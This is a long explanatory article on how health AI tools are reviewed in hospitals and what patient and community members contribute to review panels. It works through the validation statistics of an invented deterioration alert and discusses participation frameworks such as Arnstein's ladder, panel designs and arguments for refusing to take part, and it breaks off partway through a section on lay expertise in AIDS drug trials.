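# Patients and community members on panels that review health AI: what lived experience contributes

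## How health AI is reviewed, and how patients came to have a part in it

Health AI is a loose term for software that applies statistics or machine learning to medical care or to the running of hospitals. Such tools may estimate a patient's risk of a particular event, mark suspicious areas on a scan, or turn a recorded consultation into a written note. They are now common in US hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 81% of hospitals used some kind of AI in 2025.

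Before a hospital starts using a health AI tool, and at intervals afterwards, someone has to judge whether it works and whether it belongs there. A group that does this is a review panel, which advises or decides on whether and how the hospital will use the tool. Most members are clinicians, data scientists, managers and ethicists. A few panels also include patient members, for their experience as patients or caregivers, and community members, who know a group or place that the tool will affect. The case for including them draws on a research tradition much older than health AI.

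### One tool on its way through review

Suppose a hospital wants to buy software that alerts nurses when inpatients are getting worse. Every hour, it uses each patient's pulse, blood pressure, blood results and nursing notes from the electronic record to compute a score from 0 to 100. When the score passes 60, it messages the nurse in charge. This example is invented, but 70% of the hospitals that Richwine and colleagues studied used AI to predict the course or risks of inpatients' illness.

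Review usually starts with paperwork. *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)* (Wells, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the process that one large American health system designed for itself. A clinical leader accountable for the tool fills in a form stating the problem it should solve, its intended use, the expected benefits, the risks (with a worst case), the evidence so far and any approval from the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration. Reviewers then apply a short checklist for low-risk tools or a longer review, and rate the tool's risk as low, moderate or high. An alert of this kind would hardly count as low risk, since a patient it misses may die.

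The next step is validation, which means testing whether a tool does what its makers claim, on the people and in the setting where the hospital will use it. The vendor's evidence comes from other hospitals, so the data team runs the software on the records of 10,000 past admissions that were not used to build it (the test data) and compares its alerts with what happened. The team first has to define "getting worse", because every later number depends on that definition. Here it means death or an unplanned move to intensive care within 24 hours, which happened to 500 of the 10,000 patients.

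| | Got worse | Did not get worse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| No alert | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients who got worse for whom the tool raised an alert, here 400 of 500, or 80%. Specificity is the share of the other patients for whom it raised no alert, here 8,550 of 9,500, or 90%. Both figures sound good, but a nurse who receives an alert wants to know how likely that patient is to be in trouble, which neither figure measures. That likelihood is the positive predictive value, here 400 of 1,350, or about 30%, so about seven in ten alerts are false.

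Predictive value also depends on how common the event is, a quantity known as prevalence:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If the same alert were used at a hospital where only 1% of patients get worse, its predictive value would drop from 30% to about 7.5%, even with the same sensitivity and specificity. This is one reason a good result elsewhere does not show that an alert will work well locally.

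Vendors often quote a single figure instead, the area under the curve (AUC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who got worse had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. AUC measures how well the tool ranks patients, and does not depend on the hospital's threshold, the score above which the alert goes off. Wells and colleagues want reviewers to look at more than AUC, including calibration. If a tool is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk will get worse. Reviewers also need to consider the threshold separately, because lowering it catches more sick patients but causes more false alarms, and they cannot decide from statistics alone whether a missed patient or a false alarm is worse.

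All these figures are averages. Subgroup performance is how well the tool works for one group of patients, measured separately. Suppose that 100 of the 500 patients who got worse needed an interpreter, and that the tool caught 60 of them and 340 of the other 400. Sensitivity is then 60% for the first group and 85% for the second, but the overall 80% doesn't show this difference. Such comparisons are unreliable when the numbers are small. If the group had only ten patients and the tool caught six, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Gaps between groups do occur in practice. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, cite earlier analyses of sepsis and risk-scoring algorithms, in which models trained on skewed historical data could underestimate risk in non-white patients, leading to fewer alerts and later treatment. They argue that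 hospitals should treat bias as a danger to patients and not only as a technical fault.

A test on past records can give the software information it would not have had on a working ward. For example, a blood result may carry the time the nurse drew the sample, even though the ward received the result two hours later. Many hospitals therefore begin with a silent trial, in which the tool scores real patients as they come in but staff do not see the scores. The trial also shows how much work the alerts would create. At 30,000 admissions a year, the test figures imply about eleven alerts a day, about eight of them false. The hospital can then launch the tool on one or two wards to find out whether nurses act on the alerts and whether patients do better as a result.

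Review continues after launch, mainly because the data feeding a tool change over time and vendors update its software. These reasons come from *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, guidance issued in 2025 by the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. The closer a tool is to decisions about care, the more often the hospital should check it. Alerts are hard to monitor because if a nurse responds to one and the patient recovers, the record shows an alert followed by no emergency, just as it would for a false alarm.

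Patients and families have long been among the first to notice when care goes wrong, but Joyce and colleagues observe that most hospital AI is invisible to them. A daughter may complain that nobody came when her father was struggling to breathe, without knowing that software had rated him stable. The hospital may then file her complaint as a staffing problem.

### Who does the reviewing

The best figures on who reviews predictive AI in hospitals come from *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, a 2025 data brief from ONC, the US government's office for health information technology. Among hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 66% said a dedicated committee or task force was accountable for evaluating it. Department leaders were named by 60%, a committee on clinical decision support or another general committee by 56%, a senior executive by 55% and IT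 staff by 41%. Most hospitals named more than one. At least some predictive tools had been tested for accuracy on the hospital's own patient data at 82% of hospitals, and for bias at 74%, but only 57% had tested all or most of their tools for bias. The hospitals reported these figures themselves, typically through their chief information officer.

Joyce and colleagues recommend two teams for each tool, with as few people as possible on both. The deployment team would include someone who knows the ward's routines and someone who knows the software, and the governance team would oversee its work. In the system that Wells and colleagues describe, reviewers with data science training refer hard cases to a body with ethical, legal, technical, operational and clinical expertise. In *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues (2026) compared 19 published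 frameworks for governing health AI. They found that 18 covered validation, 16 covered monitoring, and all 19 gave an important role to bodies drawn from several disciplines. Most of the frameworks gave little guidance on how a hospital might carry out their advice.

In *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, a 2025 interview study, a British radiologist said of the NHS trusts that run the country's hospitals, "Many trusts still don't have AI committees." The radiologist added that the trusts didn't know who should sit on one.

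### Research with people instead of on them

The idea that people affected by health AI should help review it owes much to community-based participatory research (CBPR), in which community members share in decisions at every stage, from choosing the question to using the results. Historians of CBPR usually trace it to two sources.

In the 1940s, Kurt Lewin, a German-born psychologist in the United States, argued for what he called action research. He wanted social scientists to study problems such as discrimination by trying to change them. They would plan a step, take it, find out what it did, and use the result to plan the next one. Researchers still directed much of the work.

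The other source is Latin American and more political. Paulo Freire, a Brazilian educator, taught poor adults to read by starting from the words and problems of their own lives. In *Pedagogy of the Oppressed*, published in English in 1970, he attacked what he called the banking model of education, where a teacher deposits knowledge in passive pupils. Orlando Fals Borda, a Colombian sociologist who worked with peasant organisations in the 1970s, drew the conclusion that people who can analyse their own situation can also help to research it. He treated what peasants knew as knowledge in its own right, and held that researchers should return their findings to the community in a form it could use. CBPR inherited the cycle of action and inquiry from Lewin, and the question of who has the power to define the problem from Freire and Fals Borda.

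In 1998 Barbara Israel, a public health researcher at the University of Michigan, and her colleagues Amy Schulz, Edith Parker and Adam Becker set out eight principles for work of this kind in the *Annual Review of Public Health*:

1. It recognises the community as a unit of identity. That may be a neighbourhood, or a scattered group whose members feel they belong together.
2. It builds on strengths and resources that the community already has.
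3. The partners collaborate in all phases of the research.
4. It combines knowledge and action for the benefit of all partners.
5. The partners learn from one another, in a process that pays attention to social inequalities.
6. The work proceeds in repeated cycles.
7. It takes a positive view of health, as well-being and more than the absence of disease, and considers the social and economic conditions behind it.
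8. All partners receive the findings and have a part in making them known.

Israel and colleagues offered these as aims that a project might meet to varying degrees. A hospital review panel usually falls well short of them. A CBPR project on the invented alert would have begun before the alert existed, by working out with patients and families whether late detection was the problem on those wards at all. A panel that meets to examine a finished product can no longer ask that question to much effect, however well it treats its members.

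Most panels practise something closer to patient and public involvement, a mainly British term for doing research with patients and the public, rather than on them, or making service decisions with them. It covers anything from commenting on a leaflet to helping to run a study, and does not require shared control. British research funders have promoted it since the 1990s. By then, AIDS activists in the United States had already won a say in how scientists tested drugs. Hospitals adopted similar ideas in their management. *Evaluation of the Implementation and Contribution of Patient Partners*, a study of a university hospital's steering committee in Quebec, describes a model used in the province since 2015 that treats the knowledge of people living with an illness as a complement to professional knowledge at every level of an organisation. Patients in such systems may sit on advisory councils,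 ethics committees, boards of directors and, more recently, AI review panels.

### What does not count as involvement

A hospital can collect patients' opinions or study patients without involving them in decisions. These three activities are easy to confuse because the same people may take part in each.

An opinion survey shows how common different views are in a population. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI, 2026) commissioned NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to conduct a national survey on trust in health AI. A survey can reach far more people than any panel can seat. But respondents do not examine a particular tool's test results, cannot ask for another analysis, and have no vote on whether a hospital starts using the tool.

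Research participants supply data that somebody else interprets. The 21 participants in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* (2026) all belonged to patient and family advisory councils. They normally advise hospitals, but for this study they filled in a questionnaire, and 20 of them gave interviews. On a five-point scale, they agreed that all patients should be informed about how AI is used (an average of 4.48) and firmly rejected letting it make treatment decisions on its own (1.38). Their answers could well be useful to a review panel, but taking part in the study did not make them members of one. The patients behind the 10,000 admissions in the invented test are even less involved, because their records contribute to the result but most of them will never hear of it.

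Involvement means a role in the work or the decisions, and that role can be narrow. In *the FINESSE (Artificial Intelligence Stress Echo) study*, a project to predict risk in people having a heart scan under stress, a patient and public group examined the use of confidential records without consent. The group contributed to the official approval process and has continued to meet to oversee how the researchers handle the data. It had no part in the initial design or in defining the analytical methods. This still counts as involvement, but it would be misleading to say that patients helped validate the model.

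The research literature does not distinguish these roles very well. *Ensuring patient and public involvement in the transition to AI‐assisted mental health*, a 2021 review, covered people involved as technology users, research subjects, public reviewers, patient representatives or co-researchers. *Facilitating public involvement in research about healthcare AI* (2024) examined how far 62 studies of public views presented the public as active contributors to governance, which a study of opinions does not have to do.

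*From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity*, a 2026 case study of clinical AI, also distinguishes between patients informing the design of a system and patients helping to oversee it once it is running. Most published guidance concerns design. In the health system that Wells and colleagues describe, for example, staff interviewed patients, leaders, clinicians and developers about what a good review process would need. Health system leaders and AI experts then turned the answers into a procedure at a workshop. Patients helped to shape the rules of review, but the published list of people needed to run it reserves no place for them.

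### How often patients take part

A widely circulated figure on community engagement in health AI is wrong as usually stated. In the blog post *Without Patient Input, AI for Healthcare is Fundamentally Flawed*, El-Bassel (2026), a professor of social work at Columbia University, cites a review of 10,880 articles on health AI in which fewer than 0.2% included community engagement. El-Bassel concludes that over 99% of these innovations were "created without consulting the people most affected by them."

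The 0.2% comes from a 2024 review by Loftus, Balch and colleagues, *Community-engaged artificial intelligence research*. They searched three medical databases up to January 2023 for articles whose title or abstract combined AI or machine learning with "community" or "rural" and with some form of "engage" or "involve". This returned 86 records, or 45 without duplicates, and two reviewers screened those 45 and kept 21. A second, broader search returned 20,791 records on health AI. Loftus and colleagues assumed the same proportion of duplicates as in the first search, which gave an estimate of 10,880 articles. Nobody screened that many articles, so the 0.2% is 21 divided by an estimate.

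In the review, "community" means settings outside academic hospitals, and a study could be among the 21 included articles just for using data from those settings. One recruited volunteers through Facebook advertisements, and another analysed posts from the Twitter accounts of state Medicaid agencies and insurers. Only one study, of a program that detects likely child abuse from medical notes, involved community stakeholders, and they were paediatricians and county child protection staff. The review therefore identified no case of patients helping to design or test a tool. Such cases may exist among the other ten thousand articles, because the search would have missed a paper that described a patient panel without using the word "community" or "rural".

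Reviews that apply TRIPOD+AI provide better evidence on patients specifically. This checklist for reporting studies of prediction models includes an item on patient and public involvement.

- *Methodological and reporting quality of machine learning studies on cancer diagnosis* (2025) found no involvement reported in any of the studies it assessed.
- *A Scoping Review of the Photographic Assessment of Donor Liver Steatosis* (2026) found none in six studies of AI for judging donor livers.
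- *Machine learning and deep learning for predicting acute exacerbation* (2026), on flare-ups of chronic lung disease, found it in 7.7% of 13 studies, which is one study.

Some researchers may have consulted patients without reporting it, and four of the six liver papers predate the TRIPOD+AI checklist, which was published in 2024. Still, the results were nearly the same in three separate fields, and researchers who had worked closely with patients would have had some reason to mention it.

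Those studies cover how models are built and tested. The closest thing to a count of who takes part in decisions inside institutions is *Environment scan of generative AI infrastructure for clinical and translational science* (Idnay, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed leaders at 36 American medical research institutions about generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Senior leaders took part in decisions at 94.4% of the institutions. Patients and community representatives took part significantly less often, and not at all at the eight institutions without a confirmed formal committee. The sample is small and consists of well-funded research centres, and the senior people who answered may not know everything that happens at lower levels.

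*Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (2026) gathered recommendations that recur in published frameworks, including a governance committee that includes patients or the group a tool is meant for. The guidance from the Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI is weaker. It lists people who "could" join the governance team, "as appropriate", and ends with those who reflect the needs of affected groups, including patients and caregivers, so a hospital can follow it without including any patients. Some institutions have gone further. *Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence* describes a board of patients and community members that advises the Mayo Clinic's leadership on AI projects. Stanford also has its own panel.

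It is unknown how many hospitals have done the same, as no survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to count patient members on hospital AI committees. The national survey behind ONC's figures could not count them because its question about who evaluates AI did not include patients as a possible answer. The American Hospital Association's (2026) form for this year's survey again offers executives, committees, department leaders, IT staff and "none of the above" as answers.

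## Deciding whether to convene a panel and what power it should have

Before a hospital recruits anyone to review its AI, it has to settle which decisions are still open and how much say in them it will give the panel. If it leaves this vague, members will learn how much power they have only when they first disagree with staff. By then, the hospital may already have told the public that it works with patients.

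### Consultation, advice, a vote or a veto

The invented alert in the previous section worked less well for patients who needed an interpreter. Suppose the patient members of a panel want the hospital to keep it switched off until that gap narrows. In a consultation, staff record this opinion and are free to ignore it. If the members have an advisory role, they make a recommendation to whoever decides, who may reject it but should explain why. If they have a vote, their view counts alongside those of the clinicians and data scientists. If they have a veto, they can keep the alert off even when the rest of the panel disagrees.

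The best-known ranking of such arrangements comes from American urban policy. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, drew on federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods, above all Model Cities, on which she had advised the government. She defined citizen participation as a redistribution of power and arranged it in eight rungs, from the bottom up:

1. Manipulation: officials put people on rubber-stamp committees to win their support.
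2. Therapy: officials treat the participants' own attitudes as the problem and set out to cure them.
3. Informing: officials tell people what will happen, with no channel for a reply.
4. Consultation: officials ask for opinions without any assurance that these will count.
5. Placation: people may advise, or hold a few seats, but officials keep the right to decide.
6. Partnership: both sides share decisions under rules that neither can change alone.
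7. Delegated power: citizens hold most of the seats, or a veto.
8. Citizen control: citizens run the programme.

Arnstein called the first two rungs non-participation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power. On her scale an advisory panel never gets beyond tokenism, even if the hospital always follows its advice. This is harsher than the ordinary sense of the word, in which people have no real chance to change the outcome. In one of her own examples, residents who were only consulted did change a plan. Planners in Denver assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents replied that the same shopkeepers gave credit and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The planners dropped the education scheme and agreed to set up credit institutions.

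A vote may give patient members less power than it seems to. One of Arnstein's examples of placation is a board with a few hand-picked poor members who answer to no constituency and can easily be outvoted by the majority. On a committee of eleven that decides by simple majority, two patient members can change the result only if the other nine split five to four.

In Philadelphia the residents' organisation did better. It held five of the eleven seats on the Model Cities policy committee, so it needed only one more vote for a majority. The city agency also could not send a plan to the council until the organisation had reviewed it and the two sides had negotiated any differences. The council could still reject the plan. A hospital could adopt a similar rule that no tool goes live until staff have resolved the panel's objections, with the hospital's board deciding if they cannot. This would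 give members more than an advisory role, because staff could not simply wait for their objections to stop.

*Cognitive sovereignty and decolonial public health* (2026) argues that communities should be able to block an AI system, demand that its developers retrain it, or halt it if it misuses their data. It cites precedents including a Canadian framework known as EGAP, under which Black communities decide how others use data about them, and the principles that Indigenous peoples have developed for governing their own data. These communities have leverage because they can withhold data that developers need. Patients on a hospital panel seldom have such leverage. The approach is new even in Canada, where Wellesley Institute's *Learnings from health system partners implementing community data governance* presents five case studies of what it calls early adopters.

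There are also reasons to be wary of a binding veto. Arnstein recorded her contemporaries' objections to community control, including that it cost more, was less efficient and gave opportunists an opening. In a hospital, the more serious worry is that a panel of eight could deprive thousands of patients of a tool that works, even though those patients had no part in choosing the panel and the hospital would still be responsible for their care. *Rethinking expertise in artificial intelligence ethics for global health* (2025) proposes standing ethics councils, with seats reserved for those most affected, that could decide when to pause or withdraw a tool. A power to pause is easier to defend than a permanent veto because the hospital can reverse a mistake, although pausing a good alert for a month may still harm someone.

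Arnstein herself pointed out limits to the ladder. Neither officials nor citizens are a single bloc, and in real life there might be 150 rungs with less distinct steps between them. A higher rung also may not always be better, though the ladder is easy to read that way. A hospital that gives patients only an advisory role but takes their advice seriously may serve them better than one that gives them a vote but settles everything before the meeting.

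### Power over the design and power over the tool in use

The ladder measures how much power people have, but not when they have it. Patients may influence what a tool is for but have no influence over what happens once it is running. *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* separates these two roles. It argues that the second requires a person or body in the institution with the authority to receive, process and act on what patients say, and that most advice on co-design leaves this out. Without that authority, participation is likely to be "consultative rather than consequential".

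At the Chinese hospital in that case study, clinicians became unsure what role AI recommendations should have in their meetings about cancer treatment. The hospital temporarily suspended the system, clarified who was responsible for what, and made the recommendations formally advisory. It could do this because someone had the authority to stop the software. Patients played no part in this, but if they had raised the same worry, they would have needed a way to reach that person.

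The hospital set up its lines of responsibility first and added ways for patients to take part later. The researchers, some of whom helped document the project, do not claim this order is right for everyone, and they accept that other health systems have developed both together. The drawback of waiting is that the people who design the rules decide how much room to leave for patients who join later. But the case suggests that any hospital can check whether anyone there can say who would switch a tool off. If nobody can, a patient panel cannot have the power to make that happen.

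### Five forms of panel

Hospitals, research bodies and governments involve patients or the public in decisions about health AI in several ways. These differ in what participants can stop, when they first see a tool and whom they answer to.

| Form | What it can stop | When it meets the tool | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing hospital advisory board | Nothing by itself | When staff bring a project to it | Hospital leaders |
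| Seats on a committee that approves projects | A project, if the committee refuses it | When developers apply for approval or data | The institution that runs the committee |
| Project involvement group | Nothing by itself | During the project, often from the planning stage | The project team |
| Citizens' jury | Nothing | Once, often before anyone has chosen a tool | Whoever commissioned it |
| Seats on a regulator's or national body | A product or its funding if the body decides; nothing if it only advises | At national approval, funding or policy-making | The agency or government |

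The Mayo Clinic's Health Data and Technology Advisory Board is a standing panel of patients and community members. Researchers, clinicians or administrators can present a project to the board and hear its members' opinions and concerns. The board has also developed a framework for assessing AI projects from the point of view of patients and communities.

*Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence*, written by Mayo staff, describes two other Mayo bodies that do different work. One, with experts in medicine, data science, ethics and implementation, judges whether a tool is suitable for clinical use. The other makes institutional policy and considers risks to the clinic, including to its reputation. A separate patient board lets members talk among themselves without specialists dominating the discussion. But presenting to it appears to be optional, so a tool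 could reach the wards without the patient board having seen it. A hospital that copies this arrangement would need a rule about which projects must go to the patient board, and at what stage.

At London's AI Centre for Value Based Healthcare, a consortium that develops and deploys health AI, patients, clinicians, data protection experts and scientists oversee proposals together on the Data Allocation Committee. Two of the patients, Stephen and Clive, and the centre's ethics lead, Robin, described four years of this work in a guest post for Understanding Patient Data, a British initiative on the use of health records. They had reviewed infrastructure plans, contracts and a great many AI projects. To judge a panel's power, they ask who has the final say on a decision and whether that matches how the organisers describe the collaboration. They do not mention whether patients on their committee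 vote, or how often it has turned a project down.

Committee members can have little influence if they do not follow the discussion or feel unable to interrupt it. Arnstein described a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, where elected residents of a neighbourhood that was half Black and half white discussed six playgrounds for small children. The city had proposed four for the white area and two for the Black one. When Black representatives objected, an official gave a long technical answer about land and costs. Most of the residents clearly did not understand it, but they approved the plan. The London committee tries to prevent this with private debriefs, in which patient members go through unclear points with Robin, who can then raise their concerns at the next executive meeting without naming them. This helps people who would otherwise stay silent, but it depends heavily on one trusted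 member of staff.

Committees that control access to data have an advantage over most advisory bodies, because researchers cannot train a model without the records. McKay, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Public governance of medical artificial intelligence research in the UK*, compared these committees with involvement groups and citizens' juries. They found that lay members of data committees generally share responsibility for decisions, while the other two tend only to advise. However, data committees include a narrow range of people. National advice recommends at least two lay members, and a committee with nine was unusually large. Their power may also end too soon, because a committee that releases scans for research does not necessarily get to decide later whether a hospital should use the resulting software.

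A project involvement group stays with one piece of research, often for years. McKay and colleagues argue that this gives members time to learn and to build relationships with researchers, who come to feel obliged to report back. Such groups have changed how researchers designed their studies. But their members are often disproportionately white, older, middle-class and well-educated, and their interests are not always those of the public. A man with heart failure may reasonably want an alert that never misses a decline, but its false alarms would take nurses' time away from other patients on the ward. The group also answers to the team whose work it comments on, and its existence usually depends on the project continuing, so it is a poor choice when the question is whether to stop the project.

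Citizens' juries are much better at reflecting a population. Organisers choose members to match it on characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity, give them information and experts to question, and ask them to reach a view within about a week. This suits broad questions of value, such as whether hospitals should let companies train models on patient records. Because juries disband once they have reached a view, they are unsuitable for overseeing a tool that its vendor will later update. McKay and colleagues cite a review of juries in health policy which found that decision-making bodies had considered few of their rulings.

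McKay and colleagues propose combining the three British forms. A citizens' forum would become permanent and debate general questions, an involvement group would turn the forum's conclusions into practical recommendations, and lay members would argue for these on the data committee. The committee would keep the final say but would have to explain publicly why it disagreed. The arrangement would give a small number of lay members a wider mandate than their own experience. It would be expensive, so the proposal includes a single national forum that smaller projects could pay to use. Nobody had tried the full arrangement when they wrote.

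### Patients on national bodies

In the United States, each hospital largely decides for itself whether to convene a panel and what power to give it. The Joint Commission's guidance leaves patient members optional. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a 2026 white paper from the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons, goes further, recommending that every institution have a committee to review AI systems and that patients sit on it. *Engaging Patients in AI Governance* (Mello, Nag and colleagues, 2026) reports that American health care organisations largely exclude patients from this work, although Stanford's panel shows that including them is possible.

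The Food and Drug Administration has had patients, caregivers and advocates on its Patient Engagement Advisory Committee, which discussed AI in medical devices in 2020. The committee's advice does not bind the agency. Even a more powerful federal committee would not settle whether hospitals should convene their own panels, because the agency never reviews many of the tools they use.

Britain has more law supporting public involvement. Since 2012 the NHS bodies that plan and buy services in England have had a legal duty to involve the public, although McKay and colleagues note that no strict duty of this kind underlies the promotion of involvement in research. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, seats lay members on its committees with the same standing as the professionals. In September 2025 the medicines and devices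 regulator launched a national commission to advise on how Britain should regulate health AI, with recommendations due in 2026. The commission cannot block a product. Its deputy chair, the Patient Safety Commissioner for England, speaks for patients but is closer to a patient advocate than to a patient member.

New Zealand began locally, when the Waitematā health district in Auckland set up an AI governance group that sought the views of service users and Māori as well as clinical, legal and technical specialists. Health New Zealand, the national service that replaced the districts' separate boards in 2022, has since used an expert advisory group to assess AI proposals. Moving from a district to a national body makes decisions more consistent, but takes them further from the people who know a particular hospital.

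According to *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* (2026), Singapore's guidelines also leave unclear who represents patients and how developers should use their views, although they recommend involving everyone with a stake in health AI. A regulator can satisfy that recommendation with one meeting.

### The argument for refusing to take part

Flora Lysen and Sally Wyatt were working on a Dutch research project about AI in radiology and pathology. The funding proposal committed them to interviewing about ten people from a hospital's cancer patient council. As they read the research on participation, they began to doubt that they should hold the interviews. They argued that it can be responsible to hesitate or refuse.

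Their first argument is that organisers set the question. Organisers decide what to explain, which risks to mention and what counts as relevant, and they tend to present the technology as inevitable. Participants can then discuss how to make it safe, but they are rarely asked whether the money would be better spent on other care, who profits from the software or how much energy it uses. If participants seem uncertain, organisers may conclude that the participants need to learn more about AI.

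The second premise is that inviting people onto a panel does not narrow the power gap between them and the institution. The institution chooses the people, the time and the format, and can stop inviting them. Groups that organise themselves around a grievance, by contrast, can choose their own subject. Consulting people early in a technology's development can make the imbalance worse. If no one outside the laboratory has heard of a tool, no group will have formed to oppose it, and the organisers can consult only the people they invite.

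Lysen and Wyatt also argue that participation can legitimise what an institution has already decided. It lets the institution show that it asked the public, and it can warn the institution early of objections that might delay a launch. It also takes time and money that could have gone to patient activism. If this is true, a badly designed consultation may be worse than none, and a researcher who runs one shares the blame.

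They do not recommend refusing everything. Refusal can mean declining a particular format or insisting on a clear purpose before starting. They would rather researchers worked with people who are already in a dispute. In 2023, for example, Dutch civil society and patient organisations in mental health sued the national care authority over its collection of patient data. Policy makers wanted the data for an algorithm that would sort patients by their need for care.

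Much of the research they criticise consists of surveys and interviews about AI in general, where participants have no power to lose, so the argument applies less well to a committee that can reject a project. Even so, the history of Model Cities supports the point about invitations. Arnstein found that residents had gained a significant share of power in only about 15 of the first 75 cities. In all but one of those, the city negotiated because angry residents demanded it.

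One reply, which Lysen and Wyatt take seriously themselves, is that refusal leaves health AI to computer scientists and data scientists. Somebody then has to guess the answers to questions that patients would have raised. Olenski (2026), in *Healthcare keeps building for patients without patients*, gives an example from a research collaborative that compared what health system leaders and vendors believed about patients with what patients reported. In one health system, people on lower incomes rated technology for patients more highly than people on higher incomes did. Their comments suggested that an online appointment could save them a day's wages or a trip across town. This is only one health system, but a team that had assumed poorer patients would dislike the technology could have designed it for the wrong people. Olenski agrees with much of Lysen and Wyatt's criticism, including that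 organisations invite patients after the important decisions, but she reaches the opposite conclusion, that patients should have authority over those decisions.

Panel members can also accept a poor invitation and then change its terms. Philadelphia's residents first saw their city's plan, an application of more than 400 pages, at a hastily called meeting where officials wanted their endorsement. They protested and won about two weeks to read it. They returned with a new section on citizen participation, which the city copied word for word into its application and which gave them their five seats. They succeeded because they could credibly threaten to organise a protest across the neighbourhood. Patients whom a hospital has recruited one by one may never have met and have no such threat to make, so members who belong to an outside organisation are in a stronger position.

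Lysen and Wyatt's argument gives patients good reasons to refuse a seat on a panel, but it does not excuse hospitals for leaving patients out. A patient who refuses deprives the hospital of a name it could have used, whereas a hospital that declines to convene a panel gives up very little and may be glad of a principled reason. Lysen and Wyatt were researchers questioning their own project, and they recognised that their refusal could silence people who are rarely asked.

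### A panel that meets after the contract is signed

If the hospital signs a three-year contract for the deterioration alert in March and convenes a patient panel in May, the panel can comment only after the hospital has committed to the alert. A group that represents patients and citizens in health technology assessment, the process by which health systems judge whether a technology is worth using, worries about the same problem in its own field. In *Generative artificial intelligence in health technology assessment* (2026), it asks how involvement can be part of AI governance and avoid becoming a "downstream or consultative add-on".

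The case for refusal applies strongly to this panel. The hospital has already bought the alert and wants to know how to introduce it. It is no longer asking whether its wards need an alert or whether another nurse on the night shift would do more good. It has also picked the members and the date. When the alert goes live in September, the hospital can truthfully announce that patients took part.

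But buying software and switching it on are separate decisions. In May the hospital might still have to run the silent trial, set the threshold, choose the first wards and work out what to tell families. It also has to decide what result would make it abandon the alert. If the contract lets the hospital withdraw after the trial, even the purchase is not final. A panel with a vote on these decisions could do more for patients than one that met a year earlier to comment on a leaflet.

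The panel's answer depends on what the hospital asks it. A hospital that asks "What do you think of our new alert?" is asking for an endorsement. It would be more honest to state in the remit that the hospital has bought the software and the panel cannot undo the purchase. The remit should also state that the panel can keep the alert off any ward until staff have answered its objections, and that the chief nurse must reply to its recommendations in writing within 30 days. The hospital should agree to this before anyone sees the trial results, because once it is paying for the software every month, staff will have a strong reason to read a doubtful result as good enough.

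If the hospital offers only the first kind of question, a patient would be right to decline and to say publicly why. The hospital can avoid this next time by consulting patients before it chooses a product. At the least, it can ask the vendor for a contract that lets it withdraw, and for test results, broken down by patient group, that the panel can see.

### When not to convene a panel

A hospital should not convene a panel if nothing the members could say would change what the hospital does. Staff can check this beforehand by naming one recommendation they would follow even if it were inconvenient. If they cannot, they should tell patients plainly that the hospital has chosen the tool, why, and how to complain. Arnstein thought informing people could be a legitimate first step, as long as officials did not present it as something more.

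The same applies if nobody has the authority to act on the panel's advice. *Evaluation of the Implementation and Contribution of Patient Partners* summarises research on patients in hospital governance, which has found that their influence depends on clear roles, access to information, representativeness, decision-making authority and other members' willingness to let them take part. A hospital cannot guarantee all of these in advance, but it can at least name the person who will respond to the panel. It should wait to convene the panel if it cannot yet pay members or let them see confidential test results.

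Some panels would be doing another body's job. If the data team has never tested the alert on patients who need an interpreter, it should run the test, because discussion can't supply the missing figures. If a patient organisation is already in dispute with the hospital over data, the hospital should negotiate with that organisation instead of avoiding it by setting up a new panel of people who are easier to work with. And if the question is what the whole population would accept, a citizens' jury or a survey is a better way to find out.

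It is harder to decide whether a panel should review minor tools. A panel that meets once a month cannot examine every piece of software, and few patients would want to spend an evening on a program that forecasts demand for clean sheets. But staff may wrongly class a tool as minor if they do not see its effects. A reasonable compromise is to let the panel look through the list of tools that staff have classed as low risk and review any that worry it.

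Taking part also burdens members in ways a hospital may not notice. Clive, of the London committee, said of developers who ask to learn from a person's cancer diagnosis that "they are taking a piece of you. Every time". A patient may accept this if describing a bad night on a ward could change how an alert works. A hospital that has already made its decision has no good reason to ask patients for such accounts.

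## What makes a member's experience relevant expertise

A patient's account of a bad night on a ward helps a panel only if the clinicians and data scientists learn something from it. Sociologists have studied this kind of knowledge most closely in two disputes from the 1980s, over American trials of AIDS drugs and over radioactive sheep in the north of England. In both, people without scientific training knew something that the scientists in charge had missed.

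### What the activists and the farmers knew

*The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) traces how American AIDS activists came to influence the design of drug trials. In the late 1980s, many researchers wanted to enrol patients who were as alike as possible, so that they could attribute any difference in results to the drug. They turned away people who had taken certain other medicines, and sometimes threatened to expel participants who took anything without permission. The activists knew that some patients lied to get into a trial because they could not obtain the drug any other way, and that others cheated once they were in. Terry Sutton, an activist who feared going blind from an eye infection, could not join a trial of one drug because he had already taken another. "You only get to be a pure subject once," he said. His roommate was putting off treatment to stay eligible.

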